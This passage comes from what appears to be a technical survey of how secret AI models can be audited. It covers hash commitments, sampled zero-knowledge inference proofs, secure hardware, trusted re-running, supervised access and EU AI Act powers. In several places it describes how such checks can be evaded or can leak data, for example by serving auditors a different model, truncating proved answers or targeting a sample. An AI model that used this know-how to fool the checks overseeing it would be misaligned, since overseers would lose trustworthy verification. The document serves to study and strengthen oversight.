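| (4, 1), 9 | proves it, keeping both secret | the committed model gave the right answer to some hidden request |
| (1, 0), −2 | opens it | the request and the recorded answer |
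| (0, 1), −3 | nothing, because it isn't in the sample | nothing beyond the hash |

The opened item is the least confidential of the three, although it was in the sample. Opening it shows the auditor only what the provider recorded, so the auditor still needs the weights or a proof to check whether −2 is correct.

Whether the unsampled item stays secret depends on the salt and on how the provider handles its records. The auditor has no evidence that the item's answer is correct, because the hash would look just as random if the provider had returned 100 instead of −3.

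### Four ways to audit a sample

| Design | Sampled inputs | Unsampled inputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider proves the sample | hidden from the auditor, if the proof treats them as secret | hidden by the commitment, answers unverified | hidden, apart from what the results reveal |
| The provider opens the sample | visible to the auditor | hidden by the commitment if it is salted, answers unverified | known to the auditor already, or partly exposed by the check |
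| The provider proves the sample and someone re-runs the rest in the clear | hidden from the auditor | visible to whoever re-runs them | visible to whoever re-runs the model |
| The auditor audits only its own test requests | known to the auditor, who wrote them | not shown to the auditor, answers unverified | hidden, apart from what the results reveal |

*OATH* (2024) uses a sample of queries to check whether a deployed classifier treats demographic groups fairly. While the service is running, the auditor collects commitments to customers' queries and to the model's predictions. The provider later proves in zero knowledge that the sampled predictions came from the certified model and meet the fairness requirement. The number of queries it has to prove stays roughly constant as traffic grows. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* notes that, because the queries are real, the auditor can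 rely on the results for actual customers even if the provider chose a flattering dataset for its original certificate.

Re-running the unsampled items would also verify their answers, but Song points out that whoever re-runs a request needs the weights, the sampling seed and the full text that the model read, including any hidden instructions. Only the sampled items would then stay confidential. This design could make sense if a regulator already had the weights and permission to read the traffic, and the proofs were for somebody else.

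IMMACULATE, the system by Guo and colleagues, uses the auditor's own test requests, so the auditor never reads a customer's prompt. The provider still has to record the logits for every request.

### What gets opened

In Kang and colleagues' protocol for handing over documents in legal disputes, the company reveals the documents that match the requester's classifier. If no trusted source has signed the collection, the company also reveals a few random documents. It keeps the rest hidden and provides proofs instead. The weights aren't secret, since the classifier is the requester's own.

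Suppose the company has 100,000 documents, 500 of them match, and the requester inspects 72 at random. The requester reads at most 572 documents, and any given irrelevant document has a 0.07% chance of being read. The requester can also save computing by asking for proofs about only a sample of the documents, but it must then rely on the company's claim that the others don't match.

The requester still has a hash of every document. Kang and colleagues don't mention salting these hashes. Without a salt, someone with a copy of a particular memo could hash it and find out whether the company had it too.

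Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, describe a system for running language models on a network of computers that don't trust each other. Each computer holds a slice of the model, so the weights aren't secret from the participants. An audit works as follows:

1. For each slice, one computer processes the request and signs a hash of the activations that it passes on. A scheduler forwards the activations and stores them.
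2. Other computers with the same slices repeat the work. Those with the first slice receive the whole prompt and answer, and the others receive the stored activations.
3. These checkers commit to their own results. A random draw then selects some of the last token's activations, and the scheduler and the checkers publish their values for these on a blockchain.

Checkers can repeat the work with only about 1% of the computing used for the original answer, because they can process the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token. The random draw is meant to catch checkers that skip the work. It limits what the public sees but not who reads the prompt, since several strangers receive the full text of every request. The computers that see only activations may also be able to recover the prompt. Wang and colleagues cite research on attacks that reconstruct prompts when several parties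 run a model together.

Opening a commitment can expose a model's internal values without verifying the answer. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider breaks the model's activations down into features, patterns that are easier to interpret than single activations. It commits to the strongest features at each token, and the auditor picks random tokens and sees which features were active there and how strongly. But the commitment doesn't prove that the provider computed these features from this request and answer. Instead, the paper relies on an economic argument about the cost of cheating, or on secure hardware.

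### A million requests in a hash tree

A provider that logs a million requests can publish a single hash instead of a million by combining the hashes in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The provider hashes each request with its answer, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash, the root, is left. For a million requests this takes 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. If the provider later changed any request, the root would no longer match.

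Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of these requests at random, about as many as in the IMMACULATE example. For each one, the provider reveals the request, the answer and 20 neighbouring hashes, one from each level of the tree. The auditor combines them step by step and checks that the result matches the published root.

Each request has a 0.3% chance of being opened. For a user who sent 200 requests, the chance that the auditor reads at least one is

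1 − (1 − 0.003)²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

For a small business that sent 1,000, it is about 95%.

In a chat service, the auditor's chance of reading a given message can be higher than 0.3%, because each new request usually includes the earlier messages of the conversation. The first message of a 20-turn conversation is part of 20 requests, so the auditor has about a 5.8% chance of reading it.

#### The neighbouring hashes

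The lowest of the 20 hashes in each opening is the hash of a single other request, which is almost always unsampled. The 3,000 openings therefore give the auditor the hashes of about 2,990 unsampled requests. A salt makes these hashes useless to the auditor, who could otherwise test guesses about the requests against them.

If each request is a form with only 1,000 possible combinations of contents and answer, the auditor can identify the neighbour in at most 1,000 tries. The hash one level up covers two more requests, so it has a million possible combinations. The next covers four more and has 10¹², which a graphics processor can still work through. A single opening could therefore expose seven unsampled requests.

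Even if the auditor could guess only the nearest neighbour each time, the chance of exposing at least one of the 200 requests would rise from 45% to about 70%, assuming no two of those requests are adjacent in the tree.

The risk is greater when the leaves, the items at the bottom of the tree, are single numbers, as in the trees Wang and colleagues build from activations. A 16-bit activation has only 65,536 possible values, so if the leaves have no salt, anyone could work out the value of a published activation's neighbour almost instantly.

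A separate long salt for each leaf prevents this, as long as the provider reveals each salt only when it opens that leaf. Song adds a fresh 256-bit salt to every leaf and another to the root. The root salt is for requests that produced no text, because their trees would contain only standard padding and the root might otherwise be recognizable.

If the provider gives a zero-knowledge proof about the 3,000 requests instead of opening them, the proof can include the check of each request's path to the root. The auditor then sees neither the requests nor the neighbouring hashes.

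### Inputs are separate, but the weights are shared

When each request has its own salt, opening one exposes only that request and any earlier messages it contains. The provider can therefore say in advance how many requests an audit will expose. Exposure of the weights can't be counted per request, because every request uses the same weights. If the proof of one sampled request leaks something about the weights, it weakens their secrecy for the whole service, including unaudited requests.

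An auditor who could read the unmasked columns in a proof system like Song's would need about 10,000 proofs to recover the weights of Qwen3-0.6B. At 3,000 proofs a day, the auditor would have enough on the fourth day, even if each day's sample covered only 0.3% of the traffic. The commitments would still hide the prompts in the other 99.7%.

The risk to users depends on the share of requests that are sampled, while the risk to the weights depends on the total number of proofs. If the service grew from a million requests a day to a billion and the auditor still sampled 3,000, each request would be a thousand times less likely to be sampled, but the weights would be no safer because the number of proofs would be the same.

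Openings can reveal weights much faster than faulty proofs do. When Anchuri and colleagues check a neuron, the auditor reads all the weights that lead into it. They acknowledge that their protocol isn't zero-knowledge and discuss ways to make it so. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, 3,000 random checks would cover

1 − (1 − 1/4096)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 52%

of the neurons, and so about half of that layer's weights.

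Commitments to unsampled steps can also reveal something about the model. Lim and Yong's unmasked commitments cover every boundary between chunks, including those next to unproved chunks. Someone who suspected that the provider was running a particular public model could test this without a proof by converting that model to whole numbers in the same way, running it on the same prompt and comparing the commitments.

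Leaked weights can also expose inputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a guessed prompt and check whether the result matches what the provider has published about a request, such as the answer or an unsalted hash of the activations. This works on unsampled requests too.

### Who chooses the sample

The 45% figure assumes a random draw. An auditor that can choose the items could use 200 of its 3,000 openings on one person and read everything that person asked. The auditor may not need the person's name. If the log is in order of arrival and the auditor knows that a journalist used the service at 14:05, it can ask for the requests from that minute.

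A random draw after the provider has published the root keeps an auditor from targeting a particular user's request, but only if the auditor doesn't control the draw. An auditor who supplies the random number alone can try different numbers until one selects the request they want. With 3,000 draws from a million requests, this takes about 333 attempts on average, which a computer can make in moments. A public randomness beacon is therefore safer for users than a number from the auditor. VeriLLM has its scheduler use a verifiable random function, which produces random-looking numbers together with a proof that the scheduler didn't choose them.

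Targeting does no harm when the person choosing already knows the inputs. In Kang and colleagues' protocol for paid predictions, customers can contest any of their own predictions until the end of the round. Audits for discrimination are harder because the auditor has good reason to focus on one group. The auditor could sample requests at random within that group, but the provider would then need a record of who belongs to it, which is itself sensitive. The provider could commit to a group label with each request and prove that the sampled requests have the right label, without revealing anything else about them.

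#### Steps inside a request

The choice of steps can also disclose information, particularly in a mixture of experts. If the draw selects a calculation for the 57th token and the auditor can see which weight matrix the proof used, the auditor could identify one of the experts that processed the token. A step that computes attention reads stored results from earlier tokens. If the provider opened these results one by one, the auditor could see which parts of the text the model had used.

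Lim and Yong use dense models, which run every chunk for every request, so the position of a sampled chunk reveals nothing about the prompt. They leave mixture-of-experts models for later work.

### How FlashProve-Next hides the sampled steps

FlashProve-Next makes a proof for each response but checks only a sample of the steps behind it. Song treats the positions of these steps as secret and keeps them inside the proof:

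1. The provider commits to the trace and to a private table that lists every step of the run with its computing cost. Constraints force the table to match the committed model and the request, so the provider can't leave out a step or change its cost.
2. The challenge supplies a random number for each check. The auditor can see these numbers.
3. Inside the proof, each number is a position in the total cost of the run. If the total is 1,000 units and the number is 0.62, the check applies to whichever step covers unit 620.
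4. The proof looks up that step's values in the hash tree, verifies their path to the root and checks the calculation.

The auditor sees 0.62 but not the table or the total, so it doesn't learn which step the proof checked. If the provider opened the values outside the proof, their positions in the tree would reveal the step.

The number of checks is also fixed, even if the draw selects the same step twice. If the proof skipped repeats, its length would leak information about the size of the run. In a pool of 200 steps that take equal compute, 105 draws would select about 82 different steps, while in a pool of a million they would almost always select 105 different steps. For the same reason, the system never switches to checking every step when a pool is small, and it keeps secret whether a pool is empty.

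The positions of the checked weight columns can stay public because each column runs through all the rows, so its position doesn't identify a layer or an expert.

To hide the positions, the proof has to recompute many hashes, and the soundness argument then needs an extra assumption about how a provider could have obtained the hashes that appear in a proof. Song calls this assumption a heuristic that all systems of this type share.

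### Repeated audits, escalation and stored traces

Each new audit needs a new sample, because reusing the old one would show nothing about the other requests. If the provider opens the sampled items, exposure grows with each audit. For the user with 200 requests in the log, the chance that the auditor has read at least one is 45% after one audit, 70% after two and 95% after five. If the provider proves the items instead, the auditor reads none of them, but the number of proofs about the same weights keeps growing.

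#### When an audit finds a problem

In Kang and colleagues' retrieval protocol, a single wrong result lets the requester have the judge order the company to hand over all its documents. In the earlier example, the requester would then read 100,000 documents instead of at most 572. This may be a good deterrent, but many of those documents may concern people who had nothing to do with the error.

If one flag in an audit like IMMACULATE were enough to open a log of a million requests, false alarms would let the auditor read an honest provider's traffic about once a month.

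In VeriLLM, a participant whose work the checkers reject can request a second check by a larger group. Some members of that group must also read the prompt, so an honest participant has to show the user's text to more strangers to overturn a wrong rejection.

Escalating to a full proof, as Lim and Yong allow, avoids this. The additional proof would reveal more about the weights in their unmasked prototype, but in a zero-knowledge system it would mainly take more computing time.

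#### Keeping the records

The provider can prove or open an item later only if it still has the data. Nobody knows in advance which requests the auditor will draw, so even if the auditor checks only 0.3% of the traffic, the provider has to store the data for all of it, including every unsampled prompt. Anyone who breaks into this archive can read the prompts, regardless of how the audit hides them.

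A provider could store less data by keeping only the prompts and rerunning the model when needed, but the new run may not match the commitments. When Lim and Yong repeated runs of the same model on the same input on a graphics processor, 4 of 20 repeats produced different tokens. A provider whose reruns don't match has to keep the traces themselves, which can be very large. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-70B, Song's system observes about 80,000 values per token in each layer. At 16 bits each, that is almost 13 megabytes per token across all layers, or 13 gigabytes for an exchange of 1,000 tokens.

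Lim and Yong haven't yet specified how long a provider must keep traces. Guo and colleagues let the provider delete its records after a fixed period if nobody has asked for an audit. A short period protects users better, but it gives the auditor less time to become suspicious and ask for a full proof. In Song's scheme, the provider makes its proof in the background soon after each response, so it doesn't need to keep the trace for a later draw.

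When the period ends, the provider should erase the salts as well as the requests, because anyone who later obtained the salts could test guesses about the requests against the published root. Deletion doesn't affect copies the auditor already received, or the activations that VeriLLM publishes on a blockchain.

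## Zero-knowledge proofs compared with other ways to audit a secret model

An auditor with its own copy of the weights doesn't need proofs, because it can rerun the sampled requests and check the answers. If the provider wants to keep its weights secret, it has four main options. It can prove its answers in zero knowledge. It can run the model on secure hardware that signs a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded. It can give the weights to a third party that both sides trust, which reruns the requests and checks the answers for the auditor. Or it can let auditors examine the model on the provider's own computers, under a legal duty to keep what they see secret.

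| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware | Trusted re-running | Supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the weights | the provider | the provider | the provider and the third party | the provider and, within limits, the auditors |
| Whom the auditor must trust | whoever wrote the checking program | the chip maker | the third party | the provider, to show the model it really uses |
| Whom the provider must trust with its secret | whoever wrote the proving program | the chip maker and whoever approves the auditor's code | the third party | the auditors |
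| What the auditor can ask | questions written as a computation in advance | anything a program approved by both sides can compute | anything the third party can compute | almost anything, including questions to staff |
| Cost | roughly 40 to 100 times ordinary inference for each proved answer | a few percent of throughput, up to about 15% | less than one more run for each checked answer | staff time on both sides |

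### What a proof costs in late 2026

Proving has become much faster. Song reports that a 2024 system took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove one run of GPT-2, and a 2025 system took 21.8 seconds. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. Nine months later, Anthropic published FlashProve and proved answers from a 400-billion-parameter model.

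*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. Because the model is a mixture of experts, the prover handles only the roughly 17 billion parameters that each token uses. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds.

| System | Model | What one run proves | Time on one graphics processor | Compared with ordinary inference | Hides the weights |
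|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | one inference | 388 s | not given | claimed |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 41–50 times | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221–226 s | 71–93 times | claimed |
| FlashProve-Next, faster version | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | a sample of the steps behind one short answer | 570 s | 103 times | not yet shown |

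The zkLLM figure comes from a test by Anchuri and colleagues. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, also on one H100. Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

FlashProve reaches its top speed only when it proves many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of 17.41 tokens per second for a single request, so a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest FlashProve accepts, would take about a minute. Only this slower, single-request mode has a computer-checked proof of zero knowledge.

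The ratio of 71 to 93 compares proving time with the time a production service takes to read a prompt. Writing an answer takes longer per token. In Solberg's tests with 32 simultaneous requests, the serving engine read about 3,400 tokens per second and wrote about 430. The ratio would be several times lower if proving were compared with writing, but proving every request would still take far too much computing. Song calculates that a provider could prove only about 1% of its responses if proofs are to use less computing than serving customers does.

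FlashProve's speed is also measured in tokens that the model reads, rather than tokens whose choice the proof confirms. Solberg explains that under the default policy, a proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored answer, but less strictly. Neither policy covers random sampling, and if the provider cuts an answer short, the shortened version still passes verification.

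The commitment must also be replaced after at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests if every batch contains 24. A service that proved a million requests a day would need a new one every 16 days, and each takes 39 minutes to make.

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen relied on technology already in commercial production. But none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of inference, and it rated the method as requiring research and development, a category for techniques about five to ten years away. FlashProve, a research prototype that appeared two months later, doesn't change what vendors offer, but it makes five to ten years look too long for audits that prove a small share of short requests. The rating still seems reasonable for long conversations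 with hidden instructions and random sampling.

#### Trusting the programs

An auditor who accepts a proof has to trust the program that checks it. FlashProve has two checkers, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two agreed on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

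The provider depends on a different program, the prover, to mask the model's weights correctly. Nobody has formally verified FlashProve's prover, so reviewers have to check its code by reading it.

### Secure hardware

Song cites tests in which an H100's protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The provider can keep using ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The auditor can run any program that both sides have approved, as Trask and colleagues did with their secret questions for Gemini.

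Both sides then depend on the chip maker's signing keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking data through side channels. An attacker who extracted a signing key could sign attestations for software that never ran. noze points out that attestation is available now but is vulnerable to physical attacks. This vulnerability is a particular weakness in an audit because the party under audit usually owns the machines or rents them from a partner. A proof, however, remains convincing even if the provider controls every machine. Song adds that attestation ties an audit to specific chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

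Providers have their own reasons to use such hardware. Anthropic has studied it as a way to protect its weights and its users' data. The company suggests it may also need to limit how much data can leave a server that holds unencrypted weights. A model with 400 billion parameters of 4 bits each takes up about 200 GB, so with a limit of 1 GB a day, stealing the whole model would take about 200 days. The limit would also slow theft during an audit if an approved program turned out to contain a way to smuggle weights out.

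### Re-running by a trusted third party

A third party with the weights can check an answer by running the model on the finished text, which is much faster than generating it. The checker's numbers may differ slightly from the provider's because machines round differently. In TOPLOC, a method Song describes, the provider attaches a record of the largest values in the model's final internal state, and the checker tests whether its own values are close enough. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer, compared with almost 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof.

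In experiments with DiFR, another such test, the output of a model reduced to 4-bit numbers looked more suspicious than honest output more than 99.9% of the time. A third approach, Verde, makes different machines produce identical results, so any difference is evidence of a fault. Verde slows 32-bit inference on a single graphics processor by 58% to 98% and requires at least one of the parties running the model to be honest.

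The third party can also answer questions that nobody thought of when the model was released, since it can run new tests on the weights at any time. But it has to read users' prompts and the provider's hidden instructions. Thieves could also steal the weights from the third party, whose security the provider doesn't control.

### Supervised access

Under supervised access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Auditors visit the provider or connect to a restricted system. They can query the model, observe its activations, run their own tools, read training records and interview staff, but they may not copy the weights. Only a contract or a statute with penalties protects what they remember or write down.

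The provider decides what the auditors see. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* warns that audits based on a developer's own documents invite selective reporting. A provider could also show the auditors a different model from the one it serves. The auditors could detect this by computing a commitment from the weights during the audit and comparing it with the one in later proofs.

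### Which questions suit a proof

An auditor can use a proof to answer any question that it can write as a computation before seeing the result. For example, it can check whether the approved model produced a particular loan decision, or whether the model's accuracy for each group reaches 90% on questions drawn after the commitment. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* compares proofs with secure hardware, multi-party computation and sampling. It finds that full zero-knowledge audits are the right choice for on-demand use, where an auditor requests evidence about a particular decision or model as needed.

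In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and choose each prompt after reading the last answer, so nobody can write the prompts down beforehand. Zero-knowledge proofs would add little to this process. They would stop the provider from denying that its model wrote a dangerous answer, which matters for the few worst results, but they would not help testers find such answers. Proving time isn't the main obstacle, since at FlashProve's top speed an H100 could prove 10,000 attempts of 1,024 tokens each in about 26 hours. Testers may also want to try the model without its safety filters, which only the provider can allow.

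A proof is even less useful to people who study a model's internals. They look at activations, change some of them and use the results to choose the next experiment. A provider could prove the result of one fixed measurement, such as a deception detector's score, while keeping the activations secret. But showing researchers the activations would also reveal equations that constrain the weights.

After an incident, investigators often don't know which computation to ask about. They may need to review thousands of logged runs, the tools the model could use, and the decisions of the people who deployed it. A proof can confirm that the committed model produced a particular logged output if the provider kept the necessary records, but it can't reveal a log the provider left out.

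### Should auditors see the weights?

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. A model may misbehave only in response to prompts that testers are unlikely to try. An auditor who can use the weights can calculate how each small change to an input changes the output, and use this to search for prompts that produce harmful answers instead of guessing them one at a time. The auditor can also retrain a copy to find out which abilities the safety training suppressed but didn't remove, and would notice oddities such as the layers of zeros in Gong and colleagues' attack.

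*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* argues for keeping auditors away from a model's weights. Examining the weights directly may leak intellectual property or personal data, and disclosing training data often breaks data-protection laws or contracts. Security is an even stronger reason, because a provider can't take back a copied model, and whoever has the copy can train its safeguards away. Every auditor who holds the weights is one more target for thieves. A company like Anthropic, which is considering limits on what can leave its servers, has little reason to let an auditor keep a copy.

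Most objections to showing auditors a model's weights are about letting them have a copy, but the arguments for showing the weights only require access. Supervised access on the provider's computers, or inside an enclave, therefore satisfies most of both, because the auditor can follow gradients and observe activations without taking the weights away. The auditor still isn't independent, since the provider supplies the machines and the model. A cryptographic commitment helps the auditor check that the provider hasn't swapped the model, but it doesn't help with logs or documents that the provider withholds.

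### What the European Commission can demand

In the European Union, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, along with any further information it needs to assess whether they comply. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

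Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but running tests on a model's internals would probably count as access by "further appropriate technical means". It is less clear whether the Commission could insist on its own copy of the weights.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including the appointed experts, to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and they have to keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules would protect a model during supervised access, but their protection depends on the authority's security.

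The Act contains no rule about zero-knowledge proofs. A provider could submit one in reply to a request for information, for example to show that its committed model achieved the test score in its documentation. It couldn't insist on giving a proof in place of access under Article 92, because the Commission decides what access to request. Its best argument, based on Article 78, would be that a copy of the model isn't strictly necessary if a proof completely answers the Commission's question. This might work for a narrow question about a score or a particular answer from the model, but it is unlikely to work for an investigation of systemic risks, where evaluators don't yet know what they are looking for.

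A proof may be more useful alongside access than in place of it. If the Commission tested a model through an interface the provider set up for testing, it couldn't tell whether the public gets the same model. Proofs of some public answers could show that they came from the model the Commission tested, as South and colleagues proposed for published test scores.

Proofs of inference can't show whether the Act's stricter rules apply to a model, because they don't show how much computing went into training it. As *Beyond Training* explains, the Act presumes systemic risk when a provider has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and it sets no such threshold for inference.

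#### ZKMLOps

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* proposes a framework called ZKMLOps for producing proofs as a routine part of compliance. Before an audit, a software architect and a machine-learning engineer write down its purpose, the item under audit and the stage it concerns (data preparation, training, inference or monitoring). They then choose a proof system that suits the model. Software runs the proof system, stores the files it needs and tracks each step.

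The case for using zero-knowledge proofs under the AI Act is that regulators want detailed evidence, often about the very things a company most wants to protect. Much of the current evidence comes from companies' own model cards and performance reports. A proof would let an auditor check some of the figures in them without seeing the model.

In tests with two proof tools, the framework added a stable amount of time, which became negligible as the proved computations grew. The models were small, though. The largest test used MobileNet-v2, an image classifier, and the others used models that handle tables of data. The framework also leaves legal judgement to people. A proof can show an auditor that an approved model rejected a loan application, but the auditor still has to decide whether the rejection was lawful.

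### Verification between rival states

If two states agreed to slow AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Neither would hand over its weights, and each might suspect the other of tampering with secure chips. A proof has an advantage here because neither side has to trust the other's inspectors or machines. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of development. Razzaq explains that regulators could confirm that computers are running existing models, which would leave less computing capacity for training new ones.

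For that purpose, however, the proofs would have to account for all of the computers' time. An operator with 100 chips could prove the answers from five of them and train a model on the other 95. Inspectors would need to know how many chips the operator has and how fast they run, and they could not detect a secret data centre from the proofs. Proving every answer would also take up most of the chips' time. If the proofs took 72 times as long as the answers and ran on the same chips, the chips would spend only one hour in 73 answering users.

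*Beyond Training* found that none of its 20 mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The verifying state would also be an unusually dangerous auditor, because it could store every proof it received and its intelligence service could spend years searching them for a fault in the prover's masks.
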